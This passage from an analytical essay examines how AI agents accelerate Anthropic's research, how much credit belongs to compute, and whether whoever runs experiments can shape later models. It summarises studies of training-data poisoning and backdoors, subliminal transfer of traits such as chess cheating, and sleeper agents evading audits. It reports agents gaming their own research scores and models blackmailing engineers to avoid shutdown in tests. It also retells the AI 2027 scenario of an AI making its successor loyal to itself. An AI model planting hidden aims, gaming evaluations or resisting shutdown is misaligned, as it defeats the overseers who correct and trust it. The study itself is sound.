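The number depends on how it is calculated. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The speed-up in messier work could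 therefore be different.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is in the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both quite unsure how to combine it.

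A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out that a model's ability depends on training compute as well as on new ideas. If training compute grew at its old rate, ideas would have to come perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so she squares this range to find the increase in labour required, a factor of 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to around 10. Using Greenblatt's exponents instead, the factor before this last adjustment is about 3.5 to 7.

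Anthropic's staff do describe gains of this size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Cotra cites more recent informal reports of a roughly twelvefold gain.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt doubted the fourfold figure. By his strict test, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours' work in one hour without them. He thought it very unlikely that the tools were that useful. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's result counts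 somewhat against his scepticism.

This counts more heavily against the idea that labour and chips are strong complements. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5 and compute stays fixed, doubling the flow of ideas takes eleven times the labour, and no amount of labour can increase it 2.5 times. If METR and Cotra are roughly right, either agents can replace chips more easily than that elasticity implies, or Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips than its earlier growth would have provided.

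The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, suggests that agents may have had little to do with Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain the change. That year OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor. Perhaps the same training method explains both accelerations, and Anthropic adopted it later.

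This fits the public scores and METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits the unreleased models less well. Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, so the pace hasn't fallen back. But nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a lasting doubling, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted. The public evidence isn't enough to show which explanation is right. If nostalgebraist is right, METR's result is weak evidence of how much labour agents supply, and the argument against strong complements is much weaker.

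### How much of the credit belongs to the chips?

Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate of the acceleration but thinks METR attributes too much of it to AI. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not the compute used to run experiments. If agents made Anthropic's researchers more productive, he argues, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips as well.

If agents make labour four times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, Greenblatt's formula gives 2.1 times the progress. But each chip is now more valuable, because the company has more good experiments to run on it. If chips cost no more than before, the company does best by quadrupling them too, and progress also quadruples. Tadepalli uses the formula's exponents to attribute 55% of such a gain to labour and 45% to chips.

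The remaining steps come from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of his post on a site that an AI model writes. He applies the division to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to additional research compute. The other 20% has other causes. Some of METR's interviews support him. One researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", rather than on writing code.

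Tadepalli concedes that the price of chips probably does not stay the same. A company that wants more of them for experiments has to buy them in a tight market or take them from customers and training runs, and each further batch costs more. If the price climbs steeply, the company adds fewer chips and more of the credit goes to AI. But for AI to get 80% of the credit it shares with compute, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise very steeply, by a factor of about 2.5 with every doubling of the total. At such prices, a developer would only double its research compute in response to a tenfold gain in labour.

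Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips to its researchers. This would raise AI's share to 80% only if, after a full year, the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading developer gave so little attention to its chips. AI's share would also rise if labour had a much larger exponent, around 0.9. He finds that implausible because Epoch AI estimates that developers spend less on staff than on research compute. With that spending, a company that pays for each input according to its contribution would have a labour exponent below 0.55.

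Anthropic's accounts give his argument only limited support. The company's spending on compute for purposes other than serving customers grew about fivefold in a year. Since 5^0.45 is about 2.1, that would explain the entire doubling if research compute had been flat before. But research compute was already growing fast, and the earlier pace of progress reflects that growth, so only growth beyond the old trend can explain an acceleration. If the trend matched You's finding that the company's total compute spending grew fourfold a year, then a fivefold year put research compute 25% above trend, which adds about 11% to progress. This calculation is crude, since spending is a poor measure of chips and the fivefold figure is itself an estimate. Still, it suggests that the additional chips contributed less than Tadepalli's formula implies, unless research compute used to grow much more slowly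 than total spending.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with the gain from additional chips. Tadepalli's charitable reading of METR is that it did so because the chips became worth having only once AI could use them. The fourfold example shows why both ways of counting are defensible. Quadrupling both labour and chips raises progress from 1 to 4. Without the additional chips, progress would have risen only to 2.1, so 62% of the gain depends on them. Without the additional labour, it would have risen only to 1.9, so 71% depends on that. The shares add up to 133% because the part of the gain that requires both is counted twice.

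The 62% matters more for bargaining than Tadepalli's 45%, because it measures what the company would lose if somebody refused to provide the chips. But a refusal is a threat only if the company can't get chips elsewhere. METR expected no significant shortage of experimental compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months, and Tadepalli takes this to mean that the company can add more. As long as it can, Anthropic only has to pay for replacements when a manager or supplier withholds some chips, which is a much smaller loss than the progress those chips make possible.

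### Can labour replace chips?

The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a scenario in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips.

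Two ways of fitting the same data gave opposite answers. In the baseline version, which counts research compute at face value, labour and compute are substitutes. In the "frontier experiments" version, which accounts for the size of the leading models, they are complements. For example, a developer might double its research chips while the leading models grow to need four times as much training compute. At face value, its researchers have twice as much compute to work with. But if a useful experiment has to use a fixed fraction of a leading model's training compute, they can run only half as many experiments as before.

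Whitfill and Wu's result is therefore best read as two conditional answers. The sample of four companies over eleven years is also small, especially as Anthropic and DeepSeek did not exist for much of that time. Almost all the labour in the data is human. AI agents that can run a thousand small tests overnight might use chips more wastefully than people, or they might plan carefully enough to need fewer.

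Later work has left the elasticity about as uncertain as before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It says the limited data suggest that AI could not keep speeding up its own software if experiments have to grow in proportion to the leading training runs, but that it is unclear whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour, but it models only how far AI can replace human researchers, not shortages of compute. METR's measurement is more recent than the data in any of these papers, but it covers a single company and much of the evidence for it is secret.

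### Small inventions and large tests

Another approach is to estimate how much computing it took to develop successful ideas. Barnett, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each innovation, he estimated the number of calculations in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the speed of the hardware used.

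Many of the ideas took little compute to develop. The transformer, the basic design of nearly all current language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips in 2017. At typical efficiency, one H100 could repeat all those experiments in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no calculation, because they only rearranged the same arithmetic to run faster and their inventors didn't have to train a model to check the result. A few of these nine still required a large cluster for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

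Barnett then asked which innovations would still have been possible under a legal limit on compute. About half needed no more than eight H100s, or no more calculation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. He thinks his method overstates their effect, because researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully.

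But among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of calculation, that amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers also spent more money on each idea. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will take about 10^24 operations, on hardware equivalent to around 1,000 H100s. That is about 700,000 accelerator-hours at typical efficiency, or $2 million at late-2026 rental prices. Anthropic spends that much on compute in less than half an hour, while a university laboratory might take several years to spend it.

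Barnett's figures also leave out much of a developer's research compute. He counts the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea but omits failed attempts, earlier work that the idea built on, and later tests at larger scale. He has no data on the methods that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep secret. In the hypothetical tests above, a thousand ideas took 1.35 million hours to test, and five reached the last round. A paper about one of those five might report the 205,100 hours used on that idea, or perhaps only the 100 hours of its first test.

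The later tests matter more if some ideas work only in large models. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes whose benefit grows with training compute. Suppose idea A saves 20% of the compute in a small model and nothing in a large one, while idea B saves 2% in a small model and half in a large one. A team with only eight chips would choose A and probably dismiss B's saving as noise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025) for the related concern that a shortage of training compute could hold back AI capabilities even when researchers have plenty of ideas.

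Epoch AI also warns that estimates of software progress depend on doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of them could change the results nearly tenfold. Better training data may account for most of the progress. If it does, a list of changes to the training method, like Barnett's, leaves out the main source of improvement. Nobody yet knows how much experimental compute better data requires.

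Barnett found that a good idea can come from a small experiment. This is compatible with the "frontier experiments" version of Whitfill and Wu's model if small experiments are enough to invent a change but only large ones can show that it is worth including in a final run. Barnett's rising trend fits this explanation, as does his remark that confirming an idea at scale can take far more compute than inventing it.

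The difference matters most to developers with few chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By Greenblatt's formula, a developer with the same staff but a tenth of the experimental compute would make about 35% as much progress. A smaller developer can narrow that gap by adopting ideas that others have published and tested, or by training its models on the output of better ones. Neither method gives it the ideas that its rivals have confirmed at large scale and kept secret.

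Within a company, the large tests give the most leverage to whoever assigns big blocks of chips. A researcher or agent with a small quota may well think of the next important change, but won't have enough compute to run the test that could get it into the final training run.

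## Can whoever runs the experiments shape the models deployed later?

A researcher or agent that runs one of those large tests can put a change into a successor model (one trained with the help of an earlier model or its experiments). Most such changes make the model more capable, which helps the developer no matter who thought of them. But a change can also affect how the model behaves, including what it recommends and refuses to do. Millions of people might then use a model that reflects the preferences of whoever ran the test. Someone with a modest compute budget could reach the public this way without selling anything.

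Whoever runs the experiments gains power through later models only if four things happen. Their influence must enter the successor's training data, training code or reinforcement learning rewards. It must survive the rest of the training, and the model must pass its evaluations with the influence intact. The resulting behaviour must then lead people to act differently in some matter of consequence, since otherwise it isn't power in Baldwin's sense. The published experiments are mostly about the first two steps and mostly use small models.

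### Getting into the training process

The most ordinary way to influence a model is to do research that the developer wants. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and wait for a monitor, also running on Claude, to approve the code. It would then train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score from a separate evaluator.

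Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, going from 40% to 88% on a test closes 80% of the gap. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy, with the other seven in between. They also helped on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

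The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the researchers' ideas closed 20% of the gap. But the comparison was uneven, because each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing it tested.

People chose the ten behaviours and the tests, but the agents had a lot of freedom in how they changed the models. If somebody had replaced the sycophancy tests with ones that rewarded flattery, the same agents would presumably have found ways to make the models flatter people more. Whoever writes the tests therefore has more say over the resulting model than the agents that run the experiments.

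This kind of work has already been done on an early version of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train it on about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released version on the same ten behaviours, which are only a small part of what a developer means by alignment.

Someone can also influence a model without anyone's approval. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to change what the model learns, usually to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training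 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of that data, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The team also found that in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

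### Traits that pass from model to model

Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, to filter documents and to grade answers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then often names owls as its favourite animal.

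Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically for a teacher and student that start with the same parameters. Suppose the teacher's parameters shift by a small amount Δ as it acquires the trait. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's output, even on an unrelated subject, its parameters tend to move partly in the direction of Δ, so the student becomes more like the teacher in general. If the two models start with different parameters, the same shift would have a different effect in each, and the argument no longer applies.

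Later experiments mostly support this, though a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models, mainly Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured by how much.

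| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

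The effect is therefore much weaker between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the trait depends on internal features specific to a model family. Other researchers have passed preferences between families through ordinary prose, but a review in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that this prose contained faint signs of the preference, which people and models could often spot.

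Most of this effect would disappear if the developer trained its next flagship from new random parameters, but it would remain across releases made from the same base model (the product of pretraining). An agent's hidden traits are therefore more likely to reach the next update than the next generation.

The result also depends on how the student learns. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student with the smallest add-on then named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But more data strengthened the transfer, and full fine-tuning seems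 to need orders of magnitude more data than LoRA. Tang and colleagues got the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, although a developer can't assume that it will be large.

Nief also found that the trait often vanished when the student's background instructions differed from those used in training, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to influence users this way. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers under the original instructions and 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% before training. Companies that build products on a model write their own instructions, so a trait this fragile might rarely reach their customers.

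A preference for wolves would matter little anyway, but in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on number sequences from the teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. They also trained a student on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. That student tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11% before training.

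Subliminal learning can pass on conditional behaviour and a tendency to cheat, which are both closer to what a hidden aim would require. But the student models were much less consistent than their teachers. In these two experiments, they also learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone.

### What later training leaves in place

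After pretraining, developers post-train a model to follow instructions, use tools and behave acceptably. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would remain after post-training, but they found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a more realistic test. The researchers trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from scratch on poisoned data. They then used clean examples, clean preference data and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoors survived this later training. Flagship models are far larger and go through much more post-training, so it is unclear whether backdoors would survive in them.

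Anthropic's alignment work is also relevant here, because the company is trying to instil behaviour that lasts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional situations that tempted them to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%.

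Training on material less similar to the test worked better. In one dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens of this data improved test scores as much as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and did better on a separate, broader audit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

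The benefits of the constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. Their survival is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to an aim that later training ignored or punished. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers could eventually use such measurements to find out which hidden aims would last.

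Seven months after Kutasov's results, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the weaker half of Kutasov's results. Anthropic's staff control every stage of training and can test the model as often as they like. If they still struggle to give it a consistent character, an agent with access to one dataset seems unlikely to do so by accident.

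Whoever runs the experiments might have more influence over later models with access to the right dataset. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the rules they were meant to follow, after pretraining but before fine-tuning. Two models could then end up with different values after identical fine-tuning, because the earlier documents had described different rules. Someone who chose those documents could affect what a model learned from other people's examples, even if those people did their own work perfectly.

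### What evaluations can catch

Before release, evaluators ask a model questions, watch it perform tasks and sometimes examine its internal activity. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* offers some evidence of how well this works. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, researchers trained models to be secretly malicious, and the deception survived safety training. Later that year, a fairly simple test of the models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its audits could catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company.

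Subtle sabotage would be harder to catch. Backdoors are particularly difficult because the model behaves normally unless an evaluator happens to include the trigger. Lindsey also worries that evaluators will learn less from models' written reasoning as models become able to solve more problems without writing anything down. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Methods for examining a model's internals could make up for some of the loss, which is one reason his team is working on them.

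Agents now do some of the checking too. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their agents' work records and found cheating in 2.4% of them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others secretly used data from the tests. The researchers excluded these cases, but the monitors may have missed others.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead a developer to believe a dangerous model is safe even if no agent intends sabotage. Agents may make mistakes that people can't recognise, especially on questions without a clear test. In that case the agents' work would change the successor model without giving them anything like control.

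### Would a hidden aim be easier to instil?

Anthropic has had difficulty making Claude reliably honest in every situation, but a rogue employee or agent might still be able to give it hidden aims that make it reliably disloyal.

This is only partly right, because a hidden aim can be much narrower. Anthropic wants Claude to behave well in every situation, including those nobody has thought of, while a backdoor has to work in only one. Training that changes behaviour only in a narrow context may therefore be enough for someone installing a backdoor, even though it fails Anthropic's aim. Later reinforcement learning also affects a backdoor differently from broad good behaviour, because it weakens behaviour that appears and scores badly, and a backdoor that is never triggered during training never gets a bad score. It may still fade, as the language-switching backdoor did.

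The developer has the advantage of working openly. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer in their advice dataset to fit the constitution better. They trained models with and without this step and found misbehavior in about 1% of tests with it and 19% without it. A person with a hidden aim would need to run similar comparisons and hide those too. An agent that runs many experiments might find this easier than an employee would, though its jobs would still leave records.

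Narrow aims also give their owner less power. A model that produces gibberish after a trigger is a nuisance, and a model that answers in French would change hardly anyone's life. Suppose instead that ten million small firms a year ask a model which accounting software to buy, and a slight bias leads 1% of them to choose a different seller. Whoever introduced that bias would have power over 100,000 firms' choice of accounting software. None of the experiments described here tested whether influencing a model changed what its users did.

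Even the accounting bias is fairly narrow. A model with a secret loyalty to a company's leaders would have to recognise, in conversations nobody planned for, which answer served them and how far it could go without arousing suspicion. This takes the same broad generalisation Anthropic finds hard to achieve. So the easiest hidden aims to instil are mostly too narrow to give anyone much power, and the more useful ones are at least as hard to instil as the developer's own aims. The main exceptions would be narrow behaviours with high stakes, such as approving one company's fraudulent payments.

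### The successor in *AI 2027*

The best-known argument that an AI could overcome these difficulties comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional developer called OpenBrain relies for most of its research on a model named Agent-4, whose training has given it aims of its own. OpenBrain assigns Agent-4 to build the next model, Agent-5, and make it follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead. The staff find evidence of this plan. In one ending, they keep using Agent-4 anyway, and Agent-5 turns out as Agent-4 planned. In the other, they restrict Agent-4 and build a model that is easier to check.

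Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised an early version of the same worry in 2024, when he discussed what a misaligned AI might do with a developer's own servers.

Neither is evidence that this will happen. The argument is only as strong as the scenario's assumptions. Agent-4 has to have lasting aims that differ from its developer's, and its many copies have to work together towards them. The staff have to depend on it so heavily that they can't check its work. Agent-4 also has to understand training well enough to give another model the aims it wants.

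The last assumption is the hardest to reconcile with Lindsey's assessment, because it requires Agent-4 to do secretly what Anthropic can't yet do openly. A defender could reply that Agent-4 is a far better researcher than anyone at Anthropic. That reply is more plausible now that the best methods from Chen's agents have beaten experienced researchers' ideas, which covered seven of the ten behaviours. But better training methods would also help the developer if it learned of them, so the argument depends on the agents understanding something important about training and being able to hide it from the staff.

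The authors' later revisions are mainly about timing. For a while they expected events to move more slowly than in the story, and even the one with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one developer's research. That is a reason to expect such AI sooner, but it doesn't make it more likely that the AI would or could make its successor loyal to itself.

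### The amount of compute or the place in the process

These experiments used little compute. Chen's agents tried about 1,660 methods, each of which took half an hour on one chip. That is roughly 830 accelerator-hours, less than 1% of the 100,000 in the earlier example. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five of them for 48 hours on each of the ten behaviours would have cost at most $9,600. Souly's 250 documents are together about as long as a few novels, and a person with no research compute could write something similar and put it on the web.

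Suppose one agent has a million accelerator-hours to study old models, and nobody uses its results to train anything. Another has 1,000 hours and writes the program that selects data for the next pretraining run. The second agent has far more influence over the next model. With only 100 hours, it would test the program less thoroughly but would still decide which documents the model learned from. It would lose most of its influence if its manager gave the program to someone else, even if it kept all its hours.

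Influence over deployed models therefore comes mostly from a position in the training process. Research compute matters mainly because it usually comes with such a position. People without chips can also influence models. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which developers commonly use for training. But an outsider can't choose the rewards, edit the training code or control what the developer filters out. An insider may also have access to later stages of training, where datasets are smaller and less training follows.

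The amount of compute still matters in two ways. First, more compute allows more attempts. Chen's agents needed 44 to 221 methods for each behaviour, and a budget of ten attempts might have missed the good ones. Second, an agent with a small budget has to persuade someone else to run the large test that its method needs, so its influence depends on that person's decision.

Anyone who wants to limit this influence would therefore have to consider more than the size of compute budgets. In the job log that Dean and Larsen propose, all of Chen's training runs together would be a tiny fraction of the total hours. The log's entries for code and datasets would be more useful, because an auditor could use them to identify which small jobs had contributed to the final model.

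## Does a better model strengthen its developer's market and political position?

Researchers run most experiments simply to make the next model better, and the developer hopes a better model will bring in customers. Revenue attracts investors, whose capital buys more chips for more experiments. If this loop works, research compute strengthens the developer's market position without the developer having to rent out chips. The developer and its backers might then use the money to influence laws and elections.

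Each of these steps can fail. Customers may choose a cheaper model, rivals may improve just as fast, and voters may turn against a candidate because an AI company's backers paid for the advertisements.

### Revenue, losses and capital

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. In the table below, the first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

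| 2026 | Revenue | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about 70% | –$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 48% | +$974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 58% | –$567 million |

About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was for short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Anthropic also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

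The net losses are much larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but they are a poor measure of how the business is performing. Nolan attributes most of the third-quarter loss to Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss. The first-half loss presumably has the same main cause, since the operating loss for that period was only $693 million. Most of the $104 billion in net losses over the nine months therefore seems to come from investors valuing Anthropic more highly.

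OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). In the third quarter, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

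OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are hard to compare because only Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI was calculated using Anthropic's method. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so the companies are about the same size by that measure. They differ more clearly in growth and losses.

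OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026). Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the money would help the company meet demand and "stay at the research frontier", according to a funding announcement from GIC, one of Anthropic's investors.

But a developer can raise capital ahead of revenue. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind this expansion, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply. The lenders were relying on future sales and on Broadcom and Google, which agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the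 largest block of debt with Broadcom's support and 8.5% on a smaller, riskier block without it. A good model helps to persuade lenders that revenue will come, but a rich supplier's guarantee also makes them more willing to lend.

### How much of the growth comes from research?

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and its spending on compute for purposes other than serving customers grew about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. These figures don't show how much of the revenue growth came from research, because sales also pay for research. Anthropic also rented more chips to serve customers, so it could sell more to people whose usage it had previously limited. That would have raised revenue even if the models had stayed the same.

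The best evidence that research strengthens a developer's market position is Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent earlier, usually a year before. It was about 900% at the end of September. If this figure covers all customers and the same twelve months, those who were already buying a year ago account for roughly three-quarters of current revenue. They already knew the brand and had access to the product, so neither explains why they now spend nine times as much. It seems more likely that the models became useful for more of their work, especially as agents, which process far more text than a chatbot answering a question.

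Even so, Anthropic's revenue doesn't depend only on the quality of its model. Claude Code, its programming agent, brought in 50% to 60% of recurring revenue in the spring, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*, a blog post that relies on press reports. A rival with an equally good model but no such tool might have sold much less.

How much a better model helps its developer also depends on the type of customer. About 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, whereas OpenAI depends mostly on consumers, according to the investment firm InterCapital. A business can test two models on its own work and measure the difference, while someone who wants help with a letter may just use the chatbot they have heard of. Research that makes a model 10% better at programming is therefore probably worth more to Anthropic than to a company that sells mainly to consumers.

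Businesses also care about price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Nolan reports that between the second and third quarters, Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to discounts and to price cuts that came with new models. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices reduced the gain from extra usage by about a tenth.

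Price depends partly on research, since a more efficient model costs less to run and lets the developer charge less. Anthropic changed its models, products, prices and capacity in the same few months, so its accounts can't show how much each contributed to the growth in business revenue. Research looks like a large cause, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of its share.

### How long a lead lasts

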